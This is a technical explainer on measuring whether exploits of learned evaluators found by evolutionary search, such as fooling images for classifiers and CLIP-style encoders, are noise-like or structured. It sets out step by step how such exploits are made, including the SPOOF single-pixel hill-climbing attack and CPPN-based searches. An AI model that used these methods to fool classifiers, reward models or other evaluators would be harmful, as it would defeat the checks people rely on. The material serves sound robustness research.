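# Measuring whether an exploit found by evolutionary search is noise-like or structured

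## What evolved exploits look like and what there is to measure

Many machine-learning systems contain a learned evaluator, which is a model trained on examples to output a score. An image classifier gives a confidence for each class, an image-text matcher such as CLIP gives a similarity between a picture and a caption, and a reward model grades another model's output. The score is a good guide only for inputs somewhat like the training examples. An exploit is an input that scores highly without having the quality the score stands for. An exploit of an image classifier is called a fooling image if the classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence but people do not recognise that class in the picture.

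Evolutionary search looks for exploits by starting with a population of candidates, often random ones. The evaluator scores them, and the program keeps the best and makes altered copies of them (mutation), sometimes after mixing two parents (crossover). This repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. The search needs only the evaluator's scores, so it also works on models whose weights are secret.

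This loop doesn't reward pictures for resembling anything, so how the winners look depends on which features the evaluator responds to and what kind of picture mutation readily produces. Much of the difficulty in characterising a batch of exploits is separating these two influences.

### Direct and indirect encodings

An encoding is the way the search stores a candidate. A direct encoding stores the picture itself, value by value. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used one brightness number for each pixel of a 28 × 28 digit image, and three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness) for each pixel of a 256 × 256 colour picture, or 196,608 numbers in all for the colour picture. Each of these began at a random value between 0 and 255 and had its own 10% chance of mutating, a rate that halved every 1,000 generations. An offspring therefore differs from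 its parent in about 19,700 numbers at first and about 19 after 10,000 generations. Each pixel mutates independently of its neighbours, and the picture looks like television static from start to finish.

An indirect encoding stores a small generator, and mutation changes the generator. The usual choice for images is the compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, which *Exploiting Regularity Without Development* (Stanley, 2006) proposed as a shortcut to the patterns that growth produces in embryos. A CPPN is a function from position to colour. To draw a picture, a program feeds each pixel's coordinates into the network and paints the pixel with the colour that comes out. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a version whose inputs are x, y and the distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and whose outputs are hue, saturation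 and brightness. Each node between the inputs and outputs takes a weighted sum of its own inputs and applies a simple function, such as a Gaussian bump, a sine wave or a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1).

A tiny example shows where the regularity comes from. Let x and y run from −1 to 1, and let the network have two nodes and only brightness as output:

- the first node computes a = exp(−(2x)²), a bump that peaks on the vertical centre line;
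- the second computes b = sin(2πy), a wave that runs from top to bottom;
- the output is the sigmoid of their sum, 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b))).

At x = 0.5, y = 0.25, a is 0.37 and b is 1, which gives a brightness of 0.80. At x = −0.5 the brightness is the same because the square removes the minus sign, so the left half of the picture mirrors the right. At y = −0.75 the sine is exactly one cycle away, and the brightness is again 0.80. At y = −0.25 the sine is −1 and the brightness falls to 0.35. The picture is a set of horizontal bands, two bright and two dark, all a little lighter towards the middle. A handful of numbers determines every pixel, so a mutation that turns 2π into 4π doubles the number of bands across the whole picture. A direct encoding would need tens of thousands of coordinated changes to do the same.

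Stanley (2007) emphasizes in *Compositional pattern producing networks* that the network determines each part of the output independently of every other part. Neighbouring pixels have similar values because the same smooth function produced them. Search usually begins with networks that have no intermediate nodes and adds nodes as it goes, so simple pictures come first. A node that takes its input from a symmetric node tends to inherit the symmetry.

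The CPPN encoding favours regular pictures but doesn't guarantee them. A large enough weight in front of a sine gives adjacent pixels almost unrelated values, which turns the picture into speckle. The encoding also doesn't determine whether a picture depicts anything. On Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016, people bred CPPN images by picking the ones they liked, and they produced a recognisable skull and a recognisable car. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some Picbreeder images to a classifier, its first label often related to the name the breeder had given. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site with vision-language models in place of the human users and compared the output with 9,758 images from the original. Giving the models many different personalities made the collection more varied, but nondescript,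 noisy and possibly adversarial images also spread through it. Both sites used the same kind of generator, but people selected the images on the original and models selected them on the rebuilt one.

A third option is to search the inputs of a generator already trained on real images. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, evolved the 7,056 numbers from which the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image system, builds a 336 × 336 picture. They wanted a single picture that CLIP would match to the titles of ten famous paintings. The picture they found had a similarity of around 0.33 to the titles, while the genuine paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched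 the inputs of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to imitate a dataset, for outputs that a classifier gets wrong. Their success rate reached 35% for handwritten digits and 75% for pictures of objects. These exploits get much of their look from real data because the generator was trained on it.

### The 2014 experiment

The experiment that started this line of work compared direct encoding with CPPNs, using two classifiers as evaluators. LeNet classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. AlexNet, which was close to the best classifier available at the time, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs.

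The search method was MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes as finding the best solution at each point of a user-defined feature space. For ImageNet the feature was the class, so the program kept 1,000 champions, one for each class. At every step it picked a champion at random, mutated it, and had AlexNet score the result for all 1,000 classes. The mutated image replaced the champion of every class in which it scored higher. A mutation of the "starfish" champion could thus become the new "baseball" champion. Related classes, such as three breeds of small fluffy dog, often ended up with near-identical champions.

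With either encoding, images evolved against LeNet reached a median confidence of 99.99% by generation 200. Against AlexNet, the CPPN images reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the classes after 5,000 generations, while the directly encoded images reached only 21.59% after 20,000. For 45 classes, however, the direct encoding did produce static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues also ran AlexNet on the 50,000 real photographs of the ImageNet validation set. Its median confidence was 60.3% over all of them and 86.7% over those it classified correctly, so the confidence score alone would not distinguish a typical CPPN exploit from a correctly classified photograph.

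Their explanation for why exploits exist is that a classifier estimates the probability of each class given the image, but not how probable the image itself is. The class probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the image is. In a space of many thousands of dimensions, the region that a classifier assigns to "lion" can be vastly larger than the region that photographs of lions occupy, so a picture can be deep inside the first region and far from the second. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that two very different kinds of picture both fool classifiers.

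### The same experiment with a larger budget

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) re-implemented the experiment in *SPOOF*, and their results remove most of the support for inferring from 88% against 22% that a classifier trained on photographs is vulnerable to regular patterns and fairly safe from static. They first repeated the original settings and got close to the original figures. They then gave both encodings the same budget of about 50,000 queries per class, where a query is one image shown to the classifier. They also tested two later classifiers, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network like AlexNet but much deeper) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer). The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

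| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original settings | 2,000 | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| Direct, original settings | 8,000 | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |

In the extended runs on AlexNet, the gap disappears and static reaches 99.91%, so the early difference was largely due to search budget. CPPNs do improve faster, getting further in 2,000 queries than the direct encoding did in 8,000. The extended runs also raised the population from 400 to 1,000, so they do not show how much of the gain came from more queries and how much from a larger population. On ViT-B/16, contrary to expectation, the direct encoding was ahead even at the original settings, though it used four times as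 many queries.

An exploit's score is almost no help in telling whether it is noise-like or structured, because both kinds can score 99%.

The last row of the table is the method the paper introduces. SPOOF is the evolutionary loop cut down to a population of one:

1. Start with a black image and choose a target class.
2. Pick a pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, and draw a new value for it between 0 and 1.
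3. Show the altered image to the classifier. If the confidence in the target class has risen, keep the change; otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat 50,000 times.

SPOOF produces a black image with scattered coloured dots. On ViT-B/16, the median confidence was 99.61% with 3.62% of the pixels changed, and it had passed 95% after about 13,700 queries. AlexNet and ResNet-50 needed fewer changed pixels (2.35% and 1.25%), but their median confidences overstate the method's success. The mean confidence on AlexNet was only 75.42%, because confidence stayed low for a minority of classes. Starting from a white canvas instead of a black one slows the search a little. Starting from random pixels slows it most, and ResNet-50 is then the hardest to fool. Retraining a classifier on such images mostly delays SPOOF.

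Encoders can be exploited in much the same way as classifiers. An encoder turns an image into a vector so that other programs can compare it with captions or other images. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) ran nearly the same search against encoders, starting from a white canvas. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the altered canvas matched its target caption better than any of 999 rival captions in 94.1% of cases, after changes to 0.29% of the colour values (roughly 440 of 150,528). With DINOv3, which learned from images alone, the figures were 85.8% and 0.61%. The same number of dots with random positions and colours did no better than chance, so the exact dots matter, even though they look haphazard.

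### Three questions about one picture

Asking whether an exploit is noise-like or structured combines three questions that have separate answers. Does the picture have regularities, such as repetition, symmetry, edges or smooth gradients? Does it resemble the real data the evaluator was trained on? Do people see in it the thing that the evaluator's label names? Of the eight possible combinations of yes-or-no answers, five occur.

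| Regular? | Like real data? | People see the named class? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Directly encoded static that AlexNet labels with 99% confidence (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Yes | No | No | A CPPN grid of button-like shapes that AlexNet labels a remote control (same experiment) |
| Yes | No | Yes | A Picbreeder image for which AlexNet's label agrees with the breeder's name |
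| Yes | Yes | No | A clean digit from a GAN that the classifier takes for a different digit |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A photograph of a lion that AlexNet labels a lion |

The last row is included because a search can, in principle, find a genuine picture of the object instead of an exploit, and a good set of measures should detect this. The three missing combinations are impossible because they would need a picture with no regularities that still resembles a photograph or shows a recognisable object, and the edges and smooth areas in such a picture are themselves regularities.

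The rows overlap. Some of the CPPN images from 2014, including a chain-link fence, a strawberry and a monarch butterfly, resemble their class once the viewer knows the label. This is weaker recognition than naming the object unprompted, and whether it counts as a "yes" in the third column depends on how the viewer is asked.

SPOOF images are difficult to classify in the first column. Nearly the whole image is flat black, which is highly regular, but the dots that raise the classifier's score lie wherever random proposals happened to help. A measure computed over the whole image mostly reflects the black background, so it will give the image a high structure score even though the dots may have no describable pattern.

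### AUROC, worked by hand

A measure is only useful if it separates pictures that are already known to differ. The standard score for this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the cut-off on the measure moves from strict to lax. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982), written with radiologists' ratings of scans in mind, explains the area as the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first group gets a higher value than a randomly chosen member of the second. It is the average score over every pairing of a member of the first group with a member of the second, where a pair scores 1 if the first member is higher, ½ for a tie and 0 if it is lower.

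Suppose the measure is compressed file size in bits per dimension, that is, bits divided by the number of colour values in the picture, and the expectation is that noise-like exploits compress badly. The numbers here are invented. Three noise-like exploits come out at 7.9, 7.8 and 1.0. The third is faint static made of just two shades, so each value needs only one bit however random it is. Three structured exploits come out at 0.6, 1.0 and 2.4. That makes nine pairs:

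| | Structured, 0.6 | Structured, 1.0 | Structured, 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise-like, 7.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Noise-like, 7.8** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Noise-like, 1.0** | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The sum is 7.5, so the AUROC is 7.5 / 9 = 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A value well below 0.5 means the measure separates the groups in the reverse direction. Only the order matters, so the AUROC would be the same if the first exploit had measured 80 bits instead of 7.9. The Mann–Whitney test, which Nguyen and colleagues used to compare the confidence scores of their two encodings, is based on the same count.

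Six pictures are too few to trust a figure of 0.83. With m items in the first group, n in the second and an AUROC of θ, Hanley and McNeil give the standard error as the square root of

[θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ is the probability that two random members of the first group both outrank one random member of the second, and Q₂ the probability that one member of the first outranks two of the second. Here, with their allowance for ties, Q₁ is 0.72 and Q₂ is 0.75, and the standard error comes to 0.18. The true value could easily be close to guessing. In their own example, with 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans, the AUROC was 0.893 and the standard error 0.032.

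An AUROC also depends on which two groups are compared. Comparing static with CPPN patterns tests whether a measure detects regularity. Comparing fooling images with Picbreeder pictures, which come from the same kind of generator, tests for something closer to recognisability. A measure can have an AUROC of 1 on the first comparison and 0.5 on the second.

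## Choosing controls and testing whether the structure earns the score

A measure that separates CPPN exploits from photographs with an AUROC of 1 may be detecting only that a CPPN generated the exploits. An encoding affects how its pictures look even before the evaluator scores any of them. If all the exploits come from one encoding and all the comparison pictures come from elsewhere, the comparison can't separate the effect of the encoding from the effect of selection.

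Nguyen and colleagues met this problem after they added a 1,001st class to AlexNet for fooling images, filled it with CPPN images from their own runs and retrained the network. When they showed the retrained network 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them (64%) in the new class, so as an exploit detector it would reject most Picbreeder images. This is largely because half of the training images from each run came from its first generation, when selection had hardly begun, so the network learned to recognise CPPN images in general.

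### Five comparison sets

| Compare the exploits with | A difference means that | It could still come from |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | the exploits have some regularity | the encoding alone |
| Unselected controls (same encoding) | selection for the score changed the pictures | changes that make them no more plausible |
| Real data | the exploits differ from real data on this measure | file format, resolution or subject matter |
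| Phase-scrambled real data | the exploits differ from noise with a photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail | reduced contrast in the scrambled pictures |
| Recognisable Picbreeder images | something other than the CPPN style sets the exploits apart | the tastes of the people who bred the images |

Uniform noise is the simplest set to make, but the colour space matters. The direct encoding of Nguyen and colleagues began with uniform random hue, saturation and brightness. The brightest of a pixel's three colour channels averages half of the maximum in such static, but three quarters in static with uniform random red, green and blue. A measure could easily separate the two for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

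Unselected controls deserve the most care because they deal directly with the confound. The first generation of a run is an easy source, but its CPPN pictures are simpler than any that have mutated for 5,000 generations. A better source is a neutral run, which uses the same program and mutations but ignores the evaluator. Giving each candidate a random score doesn't quite work with MAP-Elites, because the nth random score sets a new record with probability only 1/n, so champions become harder to replace over time. It is safer to log when the real run replaced each champion and make the neutral run accept a mutant at the same times.

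The neutral run also has to use the same kind of CPPN as the selected run. In Nguyen and colleagues' CPPNs, nodes could compute sine, sigmoid, Gaussian or linear functions. Earle and colleagues, in their rebuilt Picbreeder, used sine, cosine, sigmoid and identity for the intermediate nodes and wired the brightness output into the hue and saturation outputs so that early colours follow the shapes. Random samples from the two systems will look different, so neither system can serve as the unselected control for the other.

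Comparing an exploit with real data shows how close it comes to what the evaluator was meant to score highly. File format can distort this comparison, because photographs are usually JPEG files, which discard fine detail, while an evolutionary program writes its pictures at full precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an idea of how strongly compression can affect a measure. It tested a combination of five detectors of AI-generated images on 2,000 pictures, and the combination misjudged 106 of them. The median misjudged picture took up 0.26 bytes per pixel and the median correctly judged one 0.36, while contrast, saturation and sharpness made no detectable difference. The remedy is to resize and compress exploits and photographs in the same way, then check that the exploits still score highly.

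Phase scrambling turns a photograph into structured noise. *Localizing evoked and induced responses to faces using magnetoencephalography*, a brain-imaging study, describes the usual method. A Fourier transform represents the photograph as a sum of waves, each with a phase that sets where its crests fall. The method replaces these phases with those of a white-noise image of the same size, then reverses the transform. Some of the new pixel values fall outside the displayable range, so the experimenters rescaled all the values, which can lower the contrast. The result keeps the photograph's mix of coarse and fine detail but loses its edges and shapes. If a measure gives the same value for photographs and their scrambled versions, a high value cannot be evidence that an exploit contains objects.

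*The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties* applied phase scrambling to 400 × 400 pictures as a whole, and also window by window on an 8 × 8 grid, which is milder because it roughly preserves where the detail lies. Some meaningful appearances survive scrambling, however. In *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model* (2020), it destroys the appearance of aluminium foil but hardly changes wood, whose appearance depends mostly on its mix of frequencies. CPPN patterns can be a more extreme case. Evenly spaced sine-wave stripes consist of a single wave, so a new phase only slides them sideways.

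Recognisable Picbreeder images are the best check on whether a measure is related to plausibility, since they share the exploits' encoding but people can see something in them. Users also published plain shapes and patterns of lines on the site, so the set should include only images that viewers can name without a hint.

### Matching confidence, resolution and search budget

A comparison between exploits and photographs should match them on confidence, because a measure of structure may vary with the evaluator's confidence. AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on the validation photographs it classified correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. A random sample of photographs mixes the two groups. A better control pairs each exploit with a photograph that the evaluator puts in the same class with about the same confidence.

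Matching the class matters because search succeeds more often on some classes than on others. Nguyen and colleagues found that their CPPN images scored poorly on the dog and cat classes, numbered 157 to 286. A cut-off at 99% confidence therefore removes a disproportionate share of the dog and cat exploits, while 13% of a random sample of validation photographs would still show dogs and cats. In the original experiment, the direct encoding also reached 99% for only 45 classes, so a fair comparison of the two encodings at that level has to use the same 45 for the CPPNs.

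Resolution is hard to match because a CPPN can draw its picture at any size, while static exists only at the size at which it evolved. Shrinking static by averaging blocks of four pixels halves its contrast, and enlarging it makes neighbouring pixels alike. Either step makes noise look more structured than it is. The safest size is the one at which the evaluator scored the pictures. Cropping also matters because Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops and mirror images of each picture, and re-scoring a single crop would give a different number.

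Static that looks harmless after a search of 8,000 queries per class can score 99% after 50,000. Searches with the same number of queries can still take very different amounts of computing time. On AlexNet, Gupta and colleagues needed 73.8 hours for the CPPN runs and 1.9 hours for the direct encoding, with equal queries. Queries are the better basis for a claim about the evaluator, because each one is a chance for the search to find a weakness. Picbreeder's search budget is impossible to match exactly because people built on one another's published images. The median session lasted 11 generations and the mean 22, but the line of descent behind a picture can be much longer than any one session.

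### Picbreeder with models as the breeders

The replication by Earle and colleagues shows what an unselected control can reveal and how a set of automatic metrics can miss noise. In each session, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw 15 CPPN images at a time and picked the parents of the next 15. After 20 generations, it published one image to a shared archive, from which later sessions could start. Earle and colleagues ran each setting six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. In the random baseline, every choice was random. In another setting, the model was steered in each session by one of up to 1,000 personality descriptions.

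Their visual coverage metric converts each image into a vector with a trained encoder, picks 100 widely spaced images, and finds the smallest radius at which spheres around those 100 cover the whole archive. A large radius means a varied archive. Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions that Gemini 2.5 Pro writes for the images. Semantic recall measures how close the best image in the archive comes to each of 1,824 object names.

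| Who selected | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Model, 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| People (original site) | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The default system did no better than chance on visual coverage, where the gap of 0.002 is smaller than the standard error of the random baseline (0.005). On semantic recall, the same archives scored most of the way from chance to the level reached with selection by people. So selection by the model seems to have done either almost nothing or almost as much as selection by people, depending on the metric. Models can also score below the random baseline on visual coverage, although Earle and colleagues describe it as a lower bound. A model with no memory of earlier steps scored 0.527 and one with ten steps of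 memory scored 0.512, both well below chance, because the models tended to publish near-copies of the same picture.

Comparisons with the human row need some caution because there is only one historical archive, so its figures have no spread between runs. The 1,000 personalities lead it on semantic coverage by 0.734 to 0.730, a gap well within their standard error of 0.013. The tasks also differed, since the prompt told the model to evolve images resembling familiar objects, while visitors to the original site chose whatever they liked.

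Busy, uninterpretable and mostly grey patterns made up 10–20% of the archives from 1,000 personalities. They almost never appeared in the other settings, including the random baseline. Every setting used the same kind of CPPN, so the patterns must come from how the model selected. The choice of model also matters, since two smaller Qwen models filled their archives entirely with high-frequency noise.

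None of the three metrics penalises such patterns. Both coverage scores increase with variety of any kind. Semantic recall uses only the best image for each name, so adding bad images doesn't lower it. Semantic coverage is also weak because the captions come from the same model that selected the images. If Gemini misidentifies a pattern as an owl, its caption may well mention an owl, and the exploit then counts as a new meaning.

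The patterns may not be exploits. One of the personalities favoured the look of bad analogue television reception, and an agent with that taste would be right to choose static. Earle and colleagues suggest captioning each image several times to see whether the description stays the same. Even stable captions wouldn't show that people see what the captions describe, and no human raters judged the archives.

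### Removing the structure and scoring again

Controls can show that exploits have a certain structure, but not that the structure raises the score, because a CPPN puts stripes into a picture whether or not they raise it. The direct test is to alter the structure and score the picture again.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CPPN images that repeat one motif many times by deleting some of the copies by hand and having AlexNet score the result. Confidence fell slightly in many images. They concluded that the extra copies raise the score, and that the network relies more on local features than on an object's overall layout. A network that relied on layout should give a lower score to a remote control with far too many buttons.

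The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison edit, and deleting anything from a picture might lower its score. A small fall in confidence near 100% can also hide a large effect. A drop from 99.99% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but it cuts the odds in favour of the class from 9,999:1 to 99:1. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a confidence p, are therefore a better scale for re-scoring.

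A fuller version of the test would run as follows:

1. Score the exploit through exactly the same cropping and resizing as during the search.
2. Remove the suspected structure and score again.
3. Make several comparison edits that change the picture by the same amount elsewhere or at random, and score those.
4. Compare the two falls in log-odds, over the whole batch and not just over striking examples.

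Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture of a grid of buttons scores 99.9% as a remote control. Removing half of the buttons lowers the score to 97%, while removing randomly placed patches of the same total area lowers it to 99.8%. The log-odds start at 6.91 and fall by 3.43 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so removing buttons has about five times the effect of removing an equal area at random.

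Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, controlled for the size of an edit by comparing each altered image with a noisy one. For each comparison, he drew random Gaussian noise, scaled it to the same overall magnitude as the alteration (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), added it to the original image and clipped the result to the valid range. Any difference between the altered and noisy images then comes from the pattern of the change, not its amount.

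Blurring tests whether the score depends on fine detail, because it removes that detail and keeps broad shapes. If a slight blur removes a CPPN exploit's score but not the scores of photographs, the visible bands were probably decoration and faint pixel-level detail produced the score. Shuffling blocks keeps local features and breaks up their arrangement. *Isolated face features are sufficient to elicit ultra-rapid and involuntary orienting responses* cut pictures into 2, 9 or 16 pieces and shuffled them, so that an eye or a headlamp stayed recognisable but the whole face or vehicle did not. An exploit that keeps its score at 16 pieces depends on local texture. Shuffling also creates new edges where the pieces meet, so photographs of the same class should be shuffled in the same way for comparison.

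Phase scrambling is the harshest edit and the least informative about what mattered. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) randomised phase in the intermediate representations of image classifiers, and accuracy fell to about 2%, close to guessing. A classifier that depends so heavily on phase would probably reject a scrambled photograph too, so if an exploit's score collapses after scrambling, that is weak evidence about the exploit in particular.

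Static has no motif to delete, so the equivalent test replaces it with fresh static of the same brightness and colours. If the score drops sharply, the evaluator was responding to the particular values and not to the general look of noise. Such an exploit would not fit clearly into either the noise-like or the structured category, because its score would depend on an exact arrangement that might have no describable regularity.

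### Transfer to a second evaluator

Another way to find out what earns a score is to test the exploit on an evaluator that the search never queried. In their *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved CPPN images on each network and tested them on the other network in the pair.

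| Share of all evolved images | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks give the same label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Same label, both at least 99% confident | 6.1% | 27.3% |

Unrelated guesses among 1,000 classes would agree about 0.1% of the time, so 64.4% agreement is far above chance. Confidence transfers less well. When the two ImageNet networks agreed on the label, the one used in the search was more confident in 96.6% of cases. The 6.1% figure somewhat overstates the drop, because an image could count toward it only if it had reached 99% confidence on its own network. The median confidence in the main experiment was 88%, so more than half of the images probably failed that condition before they were tested on the second network.

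Transfer between different architectures was weaker. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

These results show that much of what the search finds does not depend on one network's particular weights. Two networks that learn from the same photographs learn many of the same cues. One CPPN image that AlexNet classified as a baseball had red stitching on a white background, a good cue because few other classes have it. A second network is likely to have learned the same cue, and neither network needs a ball in the image to classify it as a baseball. On MNIST, independent runs converged on similar patterns for the digits 9, 6 and 2, and those patterns fooled both networks.

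Agreement between evaluators is thus evidence that they share features, but those features may not be enough for a person to recognize the object. Adding evaluators to the search doesn't change this. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the average confidence of three networks with different architectures, the average still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations. Transfer counts as evidence only if the second evaluator is kept out of the search.

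The best evidence that transfer can stand in for plausibility comes from *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023). A model metamer is an image that starts as noise and is changed until it produces nearly the same activity in one stage of a network as a given photograph. Across 219 stages of various vision models, people's ability to recognise the metamers correlated strongly with the average ability of other models. This is good evidence that images that fail to transfer often make no sense to people either. But metamers from early stages are often near-copies of the photograph, while many from late stages look like noise. A strong correlation over such a wide range doesn't mean that transfer can pick out the plausible images within a batch of exploits. Feather and colleagues also averaged over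 more than two dozen models, which is a much stricter test than checking transfer to one identical twin.

Looking plausible does not guarantee that an image will transfer to other models either. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, made metamers for several networks at once and tested them on about 25 others. Natural-looking metamers usually transferred best, but those from a group of adversarially trained vision transformers looked very natural and were still poorly recognised by other models. The researchers judged naturalness using image-quality metrics and their own inspection rather than human raters.

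### Several measures on one set of images

Borji applied several measures to the same set of images, so we can see where the measures disagree. Gradient descent, not evolution, produced each image from a small photograph in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. It had to change the photograph by at least a fixed amount while one network, the source, still classified it correctly. The columns give that minimum change.

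| Measure | 2.5 | 5 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network keeps the label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second network gives the same label | 96.5% | 80% | 48.5% |
| Second network, random noise of equal size | 54% | 20% | 14.5% |
| People choose the right class | 88% | 63% | 8% |
| Edges preserved (1 = all) | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Texture similarity (1 = unchanged) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Flagged as far from the training data | 100% | 100% | 100% |

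At the largest change, the second network still gave almost half of the images their original label, while people could name hardly any. Only five people took part, and they made just 12 judgements at this level, but even the upper end of the confidence interval is 25%. Judging by transfer would have greatly overstated how recognisable these images were. The distance detector made the opposite error at the smallest change in the table, where it flagged every image although people named 88% of them correctly.

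The comparison with random noise also depended on the data. Borji also tested the images with CLIP. On CIFAR-10, at a change of 8, CLIP recognised 66% of the altered images and 17% of their noisy counterparts. On larger ImageNet photographs, at a change of 100, it recognised 33% of the altered images and 61% of the noisy ones. A result from small images may therefore not hold for large ones.

The same measures would need one adjustment for evolved exploits. The edge and texture scores compare each image with the photograph it came from, and an evolved exploit has no source photograph. Its counterpart from a neutral run could serve as the reference instead. The scores would then measure how far selection had moved the image from what the encoding produces on its own.

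## Measuring compressibility and separating regularity from randomness

Compressed size can be measured from the exploit alone, whereas edge and texture scores require a second picture for comparison. A picture with regularities has a description shorter than the list of its pixel values, because one rule can stand for many values.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a picture x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. For a black canvas, that program is a short loop that prints zeros. Most pictures have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than pictures. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this counting argument, which shows that the chance that a uniformly random picture has a program c bits shorter than its raw data is less than 2⁻ᶜ. For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than one in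 a million. A lossless compressor that shortens a picture by even a few bytes therefore provides strong evidence that the pixel values are not independent and uniformly random.

No program can compute K(x) in general, because some of the shorter programs that might output x never stop, and no general procedure can tell which. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, note that computing K is equivalent to solving this halting problem. An upper bound is easy to get by compressing x. The compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs x, so K(x) cannot exceed their combined length. The decompressor adds the same length for every picture, so it cancels when pictures are compared.

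A failure to compress is much weaker evidence of randomness than successful compression is of structure. Zenil, Marshall and Tegnér (2015), in *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results*, give the example of the digits of π, which a standard compressor can't distinguish from random digits even though a short formula produces them.

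*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) relates an input's compressed size to the likelihood that density models assign to it. It estimates complexity in bits per dimension as L(x) = |C(x)| / d, where |C(x)| is the compressed length in bits and d is the number of values. Uniform static with 256 levels has a complexity of about 8. The compressed length excludes file headers, which matters for small pictures. A PNG file has at least 57 bytes of fixed overhead, which would add 0.003 bits per dimension for a 224 × 224 colour picture but 0.58 for a 28 × 28 digit.

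### What different compressors can find

PNG compresses in two steps. It predicts each value from its neighbours to the left and above and keeps only the errors. The Deflate algorithm then replaces any run of bytes that occurred within the last 32,768 bytes with a pointer to the earlier copy, and gives the most common values the shortest codes. A row of a 224-pixel-wide colour picture takes 673 bytes, so Deflate can match runs up to about 48 rows back. If a motif repeats further down than that, PNG has to encode it again.

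| Compressor | Regularities it can use | Regularities it misses |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | common values, exact repeats close together | smooth gradients, mirror symmetry |
| PNG | the same, and similarity between neighbouring pixels | mirror symmetry, distant or resized copies |
| JPEG2000 (lossless mode) | smoothness at several scales | exact repeats, mirror symmetry |
| FLIF | which errors are likely in which surroundings | exact repeats, mirror symmetry |
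| PAQ | many kinds of local pattern, by combining many predictors | most symmetries, formulas |

Mirror symmetry is the most problematic regularity for Deflate to miss, because CPPNs produce it readily. In a symmetric picture, the right half of each row repeats the left half's pixels in reverse order, but Deflate matches only runs in the original order.

Stronger compressors get closer to K. *Critical Data Compression* (2011) points out that gzip is built for speed and that slower programs such as PAQ give better estimates. However, changing the compressor may not change the ranking of items by compressibility much. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) ranked image datasets by compression ratio using PNG, zip, bzip2, zstd and NumPy's own format, and the rankings correlated at about 0.80 to 0.95. Each dataset was compressed as a single file containing all its images, and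 the order of two individual exploits could easily depend on the compressor. Since every compressed size is an upper bound on K, it is sensible to run several compressors and keep the smallest size.

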